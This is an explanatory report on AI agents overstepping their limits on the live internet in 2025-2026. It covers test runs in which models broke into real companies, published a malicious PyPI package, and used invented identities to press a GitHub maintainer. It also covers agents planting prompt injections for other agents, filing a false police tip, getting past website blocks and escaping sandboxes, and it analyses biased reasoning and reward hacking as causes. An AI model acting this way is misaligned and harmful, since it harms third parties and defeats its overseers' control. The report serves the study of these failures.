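Some of the emails promoted a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, which the agents had built after Sage asked them to reduce global poverty. One charity, Heifer International, replied and turned the tool down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the rejection to the other agents but added that Heifer had "validated" the tool by looking at it. The claim grew from email to email until Claude Opus 4.1 was telling other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. Opus had both the rejection and Sonnet's version in its memory file and never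 reconciled them. Tekofsky found no stated intent to deceive in the agents' recorded reasoning. One agent's misreading had persisted through saved memory and a shared chat, and the recipients had no way of knowing that.

In December, Sage asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness, counting an act only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own timeline, records that the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. The timeline's summary was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may contain errors. It says the agents took great care to prove that each email had gone out and counted it as an act of kindness, although very few people had replied.

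In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct how one of these emails was sent. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 found an email address for Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. It spent about six minutes, over several short sessions, filling in the message, then checked that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59. Pike responded furiously in public. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, answered a similar email with one word, "Stop."

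The organisers then told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and soon extended the ban to code changes and comments on GitHub. The agents complied. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, conceded that the organisers should probably have made the rule when the agents first emailed charities, though he thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time.

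Willison objects that the organisers had worried about the wrong thing. In the November account, they focused on the agents' false statements, but the email to Pike was polite and its praise was broadly accurate. The problem was that nobody at Sage had decided to contact him. Each email took only a minute or so of its recipient's time, but none of the recipients had agreed to spend it on Sage's experiment.

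The new rule was also only an instruction, so the agents could have broken it. Willison first thought Sage should have taken away the agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent with an open browser could sign up for free webmail.

### Moltbook and the problem of knowing who is writing

Moltbook gave agents a place to write to each other. An owner typically sent the agent a link to a page of instructions, which the agent followed to register. Shambaugh notes that joining required only an unverified account on X. The agents swapped programming tips, discussed whether they were conscious and made up a religion about crustaceans.

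People wrote or prompted a good deal of this material, though many readers took it as a sign of what agents do on their own. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated 54 per cent of activity came from humans posing as agents. He adds that it is unclear whether those people typed the posts themselves or told their agents what to write.

A leak made it even harder to tell who had written a post. In early February 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change Moltbook's database. It held about 1.5 million keys to agents' accounts, some 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. Anyone with a key could post as the agent it belonged to.

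It can also be hard to tell whether an email comes from an agent or a person. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, published two emails whose senders described themselves as autonomous agents. When a reader suggested that a person might be behind them, Schneier agreed that this was possible, adding only that both emails read like AI text. A claim from the same month that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI remains unverified. Confirming it would require the email itself and a record of what the user had asked ChatGPT to do.

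### Counting incidents on X

Single cases cannot show whether such behaviour is becoming more common, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected posts on X in which people shared evidence of an AI system misbehaving. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes openly ignoring an instruction, so their total is much broader than the word "scheming" suggests. It covers chatbots as well as agents, and includes the case of an OpenClaw agent that deleted hundreds of its user's emails.

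The researchers found about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word for scheming or for alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. After merging duplicates, the researchers counted 698 separate incidents in the 895 posts that scored at least 5.

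Two experts rated 52 posts by hand to check the scoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. Claude was about as consistent as a human rater, at least on this small sample. But neither Claude nor the experts could rule out that a screenshot was faked or that a user had left out part of the story.

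Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which means scheming-related behaviour was the likelier explanation but the evidence was partial, the behaviour small in scope or the source questionable. Only the matplotlib case scored 8, and none scored 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that the most harmful incidents, such as deleted databases, might be better explained by a model misunderstanding its instructions than by a hidden aim.

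The increase over the five months was steep, and much steeper than the growth in general complaints:

| Posts on X | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate incidents scoring 5 or more | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The rise is too large to be explained by chance, but it could have several other causes. The number of incidents the researchers find is roughly *N* × *p* × *q*, where *N* is the number of times people use AI systems, *p* is the share of uses in which the system misbehaves, and *q* is the share of misbehaviour that somebody posts on X with usable evidence. The study measures only the product. If use had doubled and people had become 2.45 times as likely to post usable evidence, the count would have risen 4.9 times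 even if systems had kept misbehaving at the same rate.

Posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in talk about misbehaving AI cannot account for the whole rise. The growing use of agents remains a possible explanation, since OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during the same months.

The count is also not a reliable minimum or maximum. Many incidents never reach X because companies keep them confidential or users don't notice them. The people who do post tend to work in technology and to share dramatic cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number is almost certainly higher but say they cannot estimate by how much.

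Calculating the rate of incidents would require the total number of uses, including those in which nothing went wrong. AI companies could supply part of that total from their own records, but they have no records of open models running on private computers. Even when an agent uses their commercial models, they may see only part of what it does. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent did.

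## What have agents done on the live internet during tests?

In tests during 2026, agents broke into companies' systems, published malicious code, invented people to put pressure on a volunteer programmer and sent the police a false tip about a murder. The testers did not intend any of this. These cases are better documented than those of privately run agents, because testers keep a transcript of each run and usually know how many runs there were. But most of the accounts come from the organisations responsible, which often withhold the names of the people and companies affected.

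Some testers connected agents to the internet on purpose, so that they could search the web or download software. Others connected them by mistake while telling them they were offline. An agent can also get online by itself. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile but detailed account of the year's incidents, reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion first.

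### Access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth case, which had occurred in January. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but they set no limits on where it could look for the text. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, and neither company knew.

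Anthropic had also switched off the monitoring and classifiers that normally accompany its public models. Classifiers are filters that detect and block misuse, in this case help with cyberattacks. Testers remove them to measure what a model can do without them. The models kept their safety training. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three attacks in the July report.

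In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 found a document that told the fictional company's new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The agent noticed that the package didn't exist. If it published a malicious package under that name, the company's computers would install it.

The agent needed an account to publish on PyPI, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It could not find a free number, so it tried payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted, opened the account and published the package.

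Withholding a mailbox did not keep this agent from publishing code. The agent used its open internet connection to get a mailbox for itself, though this took a long time.

Mythos 5 settled on its plan within about 70 actions but published the package only after roughly 1,400. The runs in these incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person watching this one would probably have had hours to intervene. A warning sign also appeared early in the agent's written reasoning, where it noted that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

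The package stayed online for about an hour, until PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware, not to ordinary programmers. However, one firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter the firm's live database. The session ran out of time while the agent was preparing another malicious package.

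Claude Opus 4.7 did more direct damage. The fictional company in its exercise shared its name with a real company's website, and in four runs the agent attacked the real company. It took credentials, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the agent identified the company as real at some point in its reasoning but carried on.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the system had nothing to do with the exercise. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring because the model was the newest of the three models. Anthropic then reran the model from points in the same transcript, and the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

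In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled the machine it was supposed to attack, which made the exercise impossible to complete, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026). The agent tried to quit eight times and failed each time. It then found a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed one person's personal information. Anthropic considers this case less worrying than the others because the agent tried to quit.

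Anthropic managed to reach two victims in July, and neither had noticed anything. In its first report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it had changed its mind and also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to conduct its own investigation, with access to transcripts and staff.

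The July report found its three incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how often a connected agent oversteps, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have gone online, whether or not it tried, and the search missed the January case.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a much smaller set of runs and deliberately connected all of its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, using seven models, to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The agents could download tools from the open internet. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction.

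In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside what their testers had asked for or allowed:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Mythos 5 clearly did worst, but the table is weaker evidence about the other models than it looks. The five models with clean records averaged about nine runs each, and a model that overstepped in one run out of ten would have a 39 per cent chance of completing nine runs without an incident. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not all separate events. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution,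 though agents overstepped in runs without this fault too.

In one sustained effort, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also bypassed some of GitHub's network restrictions.

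The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public was also suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. As in the matplotlib case, the project depended on a person willing to read a stranger's code and reject it, but this time several invented people were arguing for the code to be accepted.

The agent also sent people messages and files meant to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It planted instructions where it expected other automated systems to read them. Prompt injection attacks on agents usually come from people, but in this test an agent attempted them on other people's agents.

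AISI's security staff noticed the activity on 28 July, when their monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped every run within an hour. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days, because the monitoring covered the institute's systems in general and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, it says some actions had a limited effect outside the test, and the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

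These results come from a test that encouraged attacks, with filters off and a difficult target, and AISI warns against applying the numbers to ordinary use. It is harder to attribute the false identities to the test conditions, because the exercise asked for an attack on a simulated network, not a persuasive campaign against a volunteer.

### A false murder tip and real government forms

Agents also overstepped in tests unrelated to hacking. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude submitted forms it should not have and worked around limits on data, software and its own tools. According to Freedom Bunker, most occurred during public benchmarks that developers deliberately run on the live web, such as BrowseComp, which tests web research, and OSWorld, which tests computer use. Others occurred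 while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for daily work.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Its job was to invent sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. It filled in the form about one murder, writing that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It sent the form without a name or contact details.

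The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or doing anything destructive, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the agent was producing example content for its assignment and was not trying to deceive anybody. This is plausible, but a detective reading the tip would still have thought it came from a possible witness. Cyber classifiers would probably not have helped, because a short false statement in a public form is not technically unusual.

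The tip did no known harm, because the police department's software marked it as spam, so it never reached the unit that reviews tips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the police also found no unauthorised access to their systems. The police objected that the company had taken more than two months to discover the tip and tell them.

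Two other errors led agents to submit forms on real sites during tests that should have been harmless. In the first, testers gave an unreleased research model a mock-up of a government form to complete. The mock-up did not load, so the agent went to the real government site and submitted the form there. This happened several times. In the second, testers let Haiku 4.5 fill in real forms but told it to stop before the final step. It sometimes submitted them anyway because it expected another confirmation screen, according to the Japanese trade site @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026).

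Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. The applications were incomplete, and the department never processed them. An official might have needed some time to rule out a complete application with invented details.

Haiku's mistake would be hard to prevent with a better instruction, because the agent already had the right one and misjudged which button was final. Websites put the final step in different places, and a person filling in an unfamiliar form can make the same mistake, though people rarely fill in hundreds of forms as practice.

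### When a website refused or failed

Several incidents began when a site refused an agent's requests. The most serious case began on 18 June, when a research team at OpenAI used an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. *OpenAI-Agent knackt Australiens Medicare-Portal* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent tried a statistics portal of Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. After the portal blocked its requests several times, the agent found a way past the block.

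The agent reached both public and non-public data, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that it reached four Australian government systems. The researchers had deliberately connected the agent and given it an ordinary question. Unlike the agents in the capture-the-flag exercises, it was not told to attack anything or falsely told that it was offline, so the case is more relevant to everyday use than most of the others.

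Anthropic's October cases include smaller incidents of the same kind. During a scientific analysis, Claude Mythos Preview needed a public tool on a university's website. When the tool returned an error, the agent exploited a flaw in the site to run the calculation on the university's server. In another test, Mythos 5 needed data that was free to anyone who accepted the terms of use. Its tools gave it no direct way to accept them, but it did so indirectly.

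Mythos 5 also obtained restricted data from a local government's property map. While an Anthropic researcher was using the model for routine work, it queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. Nobody was testing the model during that work, so the behaviour does not occur only in artificial tests.

Several models, including Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, also bypassed a limit Anthropic had placed on their web-fetching tool. The operator of an outside service they used to do this noticed the traffic and wrote to Anthropic.

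Anthropic says that the October cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the summer's break-ins. That seems fair judging by the consequences, since the known losses were things like an unpaid fee and some computing time. But the agent that ran a calculation on the university's server had gained the ability to run commands on someone else's machine, and the result was harmless only because of the task it was doing. Anthropic concedes that the same behavior could do far more damage in stronger models.

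### Agents that left messages for each other

An agent that can write to a public site can leave text for other agents, even if its testers intended each run to be separate. In AISI's tests, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with any others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

If one agent leaves accounts for the next, the second agent starts with access that its testers never gave it, and one bad run can lead to several more. The institute's 9 runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped are therefore not 9 independent pieces of evidence about the model.

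Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents similarly took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The site's users edited it together, and the agents also used it to cheat in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). OpenAI's statement referred to "wiki sites" in the plural.

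The wiki case resembles the Wikipedia edits that WebGPT's developers had worried about, except that these agents wrote for other agents to read. This kind of cheating harms the site's maintainers, who have to clean up the pages. It also makes the test results unreliable, because a score earned with outside help is weak evidence of what an agent can do alone.

### How long it took to find out

In most of these cases, months passed before anyone responsible knew what an agent had done:

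| What the agent did | When | Tester or developer found out | Those affected, or the public, found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 broke into an outside machine | January | August | By 9 September |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | Spring | Some weeks before September | 4 September, through Reuters |
| Three Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
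| OpenAI's agent got into the Australian portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September |
| Haiku 4.5 sent the false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| AISI's agents targeted people on GitHub | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | By early August |

AISI discovered its incidents fastest because it was monitoring the tests as they ran. Anthropic and OpenAI found most of their cases by reviewing old records after the Hugging Face break-in. Without that event, the earlier incidents might have gone unnoticed for longer. Other incidents may still be undiscovered, since little outside an agent's own transcript would show a website's staff that the visitor was part of a test.

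Recipients' routine defences often worked even though the recipients didn't know about the agent. PyPI removed the package, a maintainer rejected the code and a spam filter caught the tip. These defences were less useful for tracing the source. The police could see that the tip was junk, but not that an AI company had sent it, so they couldn't complain or ask for the tests to stop.

OpenAI waited almost a month after discovering the Australian activity to tell the agencies, because it wanted to finish investigating and give them a full account. It then sent a short email to a public inbox at Services Australia, which staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny, drawing on reporting by the Guardian, says that the agency informed Australia's signals intelligence service five days later and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, more than three months after the intrusion. OpenAI has since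 said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Freedom Bunker lists a case from May in which Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies during an outside firm's capture-the-flag test. The case did not become public until 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

After the story about the wiki, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training, testing or use. Reuters had already established that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki weeks before they acknowledged it. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for all its internal evaluations in October. It intends to keep the agents offline until it has shown that its new monitoring can catch this kind of behaviour.

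## Why do agents go beyond what they were asked to do?

Agents tend to overstep when they can't finish a task by permitted means and training has taught them to keep trying. In the incidents of 2026, open connections, broken tasks and vague instructions gave them the opportunity. Later experiments on the recorded runs showed that the agents were also at fault, because some explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems, and one identified its target as real but almost never raised the question of whether it had permission.

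Open connections and broken tasks are operational causes, meaning mistakes in how people set up and supervise an agent. Explaining away evidence is an alignment failure. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. A sealed network would solve the problem if the causes were purely operational, but an alignment failure is a danger wherever an agent has a good reason to be online.

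### Open networks, broken tasks and missing rules

Anthropic believes the break-ins during its tests would not have happened on a properly sealed network. Schneier also blames poor security in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and rejects the idea that AI companies set their models up to fail. But an open connection only explains how the agents reached outsiders. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and in 112 of the 122 runs they did nothing unsanctioned with it.

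Impossible tasks come closer to explaining why an agent would attack someone other than its assigned target. Anthropic's internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 attacked its assigned target unsuccessfully for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. AISI agrees that near-impossible tasks probably make agents more likely to break rules, though faulty prompts do not explain all of its cases.

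Anthropic's prompts also set no limits on the agent's targets, and they falsely described the agent as offline instead of ordering it to stay offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent that has been told it has no access and then finds a working connection may conclude that the connection is fake. The recommended wording forbids using the connection whether it is real or fake.

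### Replaying the incidents with different evidence

Anthropic's September assessment tested these explanations mainly by resampling. The researchers cut off the record of a run at a chosen point and had the model continue from there many times. They then edited the record before that point, for instance by adding a sign that a website was real, and repeated the process. If the agent's actions changed, the edited detail probably mattered to its decision. In longer replays, another Claude model made up the results of the agent's tool calls, so nothing real was at risk.

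A replay starts from a record that contains the agent's earlier steps, so the agent may continue misbehaving partly because it has already begun. Anthropic also used language models to grade the results. For both reasons, it trusts comparisons between edited and unedited records more than any single percentage.

| Agent | What the researchers added | Went ahead without it | Went ahead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
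| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the server was on the public internet | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope, just before the next action | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three steps earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing an established business | 69% | 67% |
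| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note to the agent prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | A statement, inserted into its reasoning, that the situation was real | 94.5% | 0% |

The rows measure slightly different things. For Opus 4.7, "went ahead" includes just reading public pages on the real company's site, while for the internal research model it means the agent did not back off within ten actions.

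### Mythos 5 and biased reasoning

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, the technical signs in the first row led it to write that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent. But it went ahead just as often as without them. Only the plain statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of replays.

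The first of the two faults Anthropic found was what it calls "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. To test for it, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run in isolation and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real, but during the run the agent had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise that the evidence was real but rarely did so while pursuing its plan.

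One defence of the agent is that most of its training took place in simulations, so it had good reason to expect another. Still, each sign that the network is real should make it less confident that the network is fake. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the internet it sees is fake, and then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely on a real network as on a fake one. Together they would multiply the odds of a real network by 2^10, or 1,024, making the two possibilities about equally likely. In practice, the signs are not independent, since one elaborate simulation could produce them all, so a careful agent might need many more than ten.

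Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it chose its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the agent published the package, around action 1,400. It rose to about 40 per cent after the software replaced the older part of the record with a summary. Nothing on the internet had changed, so the agent's accumulated history had probably been affecting its answers.

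The scope reminders suggest the same thing. They worked well when given immediately before an action, but much less well when the agent took three more steps first. The missing rule therefore contributed to the incident, but stating it once at the start of a run of almost 1,900 actions might not have prevented it.

### Opus 4.7 and recklessness

Opus 4.7 treated the real company as a target it was allowed to attack because the company's website was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. In replays, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5 per cent of the time. It did not mistake the company for a simulation. When asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89 per cent of the time, so the registration record added little to what it already accepted.

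Signs that the attack was unauthorised had a much larger effect. With the banner, Opus 4.7 mostly left the site alone, apart from some reading, and the note stopped it completely. This is fairly encouraging, because it means the agent would respect a clear prohibition. But most websites don't tell AI agents not to break in, so an agent that needs to be told is a danger to them.

Anthropic calls this second fault recklessness, meaning that a model keeps trying to solve its task even when that could cause harm. It differs from biased reasoning because an agent can judge the odds correctly and still take an unacceptable risk. An attack makes sense only if the chance that the target is real, multiplied by the harm of attacking it, is smaller than the benefit of finishing the task. The benefit of solving a practice puzzle is tiny, so even a small chance that the target is real should stop the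 agent.

Mythos 5 was reckless in this sense as well as biased. In one replay, it estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it cut its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent instead of stopping. Across all cases where it admitted some risk of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or did less only 7 per cent of the time.

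### The internal research model and the missing exit

Unlike Mythos 5, the internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real, and it concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Separate copies judged that 66 per cent of the evidence pointed to a real network, while the agent had put the figure at 31 per cent in its reasoning at the time. Its reading of the evidence was therefore also biased, though less severely than that of Mythos 5. When asked about this afterwards, it always admitted at least some bias.

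The agent eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point ended the same way within ten actions. If the agent had the same 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, regardless of what it had done before, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions depended strongly on each other, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

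The best evidence that impossible tasks matter comes from another experiment with this model. The researchers added an instruction saying that the agent could end the task with a command, without penalty, if a fault had made it impossible. The agent quit within four steps every time when they replayed the run from the moment it found its target dead, but it quit within ten steps only 40 per cent of the time when they started from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real. A working way to quit might therefore have prevented the attack, especially if the agent had known about it early. The same may be true of the early Opus 4.6, whose attempts to quit all failed.

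### From operational failure to misalignment

Mythos 5 and the internal research model kept writing that the internet was a simulation, so in July Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake and that the incidents were closer to operational failures. By the end of August, it described both poor operational security and two alignment problems. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

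An agent's stated belief is poor evidence because models do not write down everything that influences them, and their answers depend on how the question is put. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation 75 per cent of the time, but when the researchers asked who had granted that authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none.

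The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these, one of the tools produced text saying that something was real. This might mean that the model had doubts it did not write down, but the tool's output can be made up, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak support.

It is unclear whether these agents had a single belief to report. One model gave different answers depending on how the question was worded, when it was asked and how much of its own record the model had just read, while its actions stayed much the same. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The resampling results are therefore more useful than any confession, because they show which evidence changed the agent's behaviour without relying on its explanation.

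The September assessment upheld some of the July findings. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that the agents seemed focused on their assigned tests, not on independent goals. In September, Anthropic still found no sign in its four incidents that agents had other goals, worked together or tried to evade oversight. The company's mistake in July was to assume that an agent pursuing only its assigned goal had merely misunderstood where it was.

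### What AISI found in its own incident

AISI was more cautious from the start, saying in August that it could not tell when its agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how much the agent believed it was in a test. One reason, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, is that the agent wrote that GitHub was probably real but treated the programmers it was deceiving as part of the exercise.

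Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary the agent would have worked from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the agent continue in a simulation and separately asked it about the maintainer.

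After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually wrote that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. People would normally put such an order in the prompt, where it might work better, but an agent should not have to read it there to obey it.

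Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. In the bank experiment, which used much older models, Yu, Carroll and Bentley found a similar gap between stating a rule and following it.

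All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found in the agents' reasoning favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors should have favoured both conclusions, so this is good evidence of bias. Mythos 5, for example, often decided that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

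Other models might have behaved better in the same position. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The figures come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

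### Simulated replications and their limits

Replays begin with the earlier steps of a real incident, so Anthropic also built new exercises. In one, a language model simulated the environment, and the agent could finish a capture-the-flag task only by going outside its stated scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

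These figures are weak evidence about behaviour on the real internet. In every harmful run, the agent had correctly said that at least some of what it saw was fake. Messages written by a language model can reveal that a scenario is simulated, and attacking an obviously staged target does not show a willingness to hurt real people. The model running the exercise was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often real tasks create the same conditions.

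A simulation can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have done better than earlier models partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognised the simulations too often. Even so, they advise testers to take a model's harmful actions in simulations seriously, because in the July incident an agent justified attacking real people by claiming they were simulated.

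The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the absolute rates, since each model faced the same kind of exercise. But the ranking changes with the task. In a different set of simulations, covering ordinary software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59 per cent of runs, the older and smaller Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Newer models seem to be improving, and the problem also occurs outside cybersecurity.

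Biased reasoning alone does not explain the differences either. On Anthropic's test for biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than several older models. Yet one of those older models, Opus 4.6, took severely harmful actions in only 21 per cent of runs in the capture-the-flag simulation. Mythos 5 must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how far it would go to finish a task.

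### What training may have taught the agents

Developers train agents on many practice tasks and reward them for success. If a task has a flaw, an agent can learn to score well by exploiting it instead of doing what the designers intended. This is called reward hacking. An agent that has often been rewarded for this may also try to get around obstacles on real websites.

Anthropic tested this idea by training a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed tasks from its own collection, then putting it in a simplified simulation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The model attacked the simulated company in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models ever did. Reward hacking can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment does not show that it caused the real incidents, since Mythos 5 was among the eight models that did not attack.

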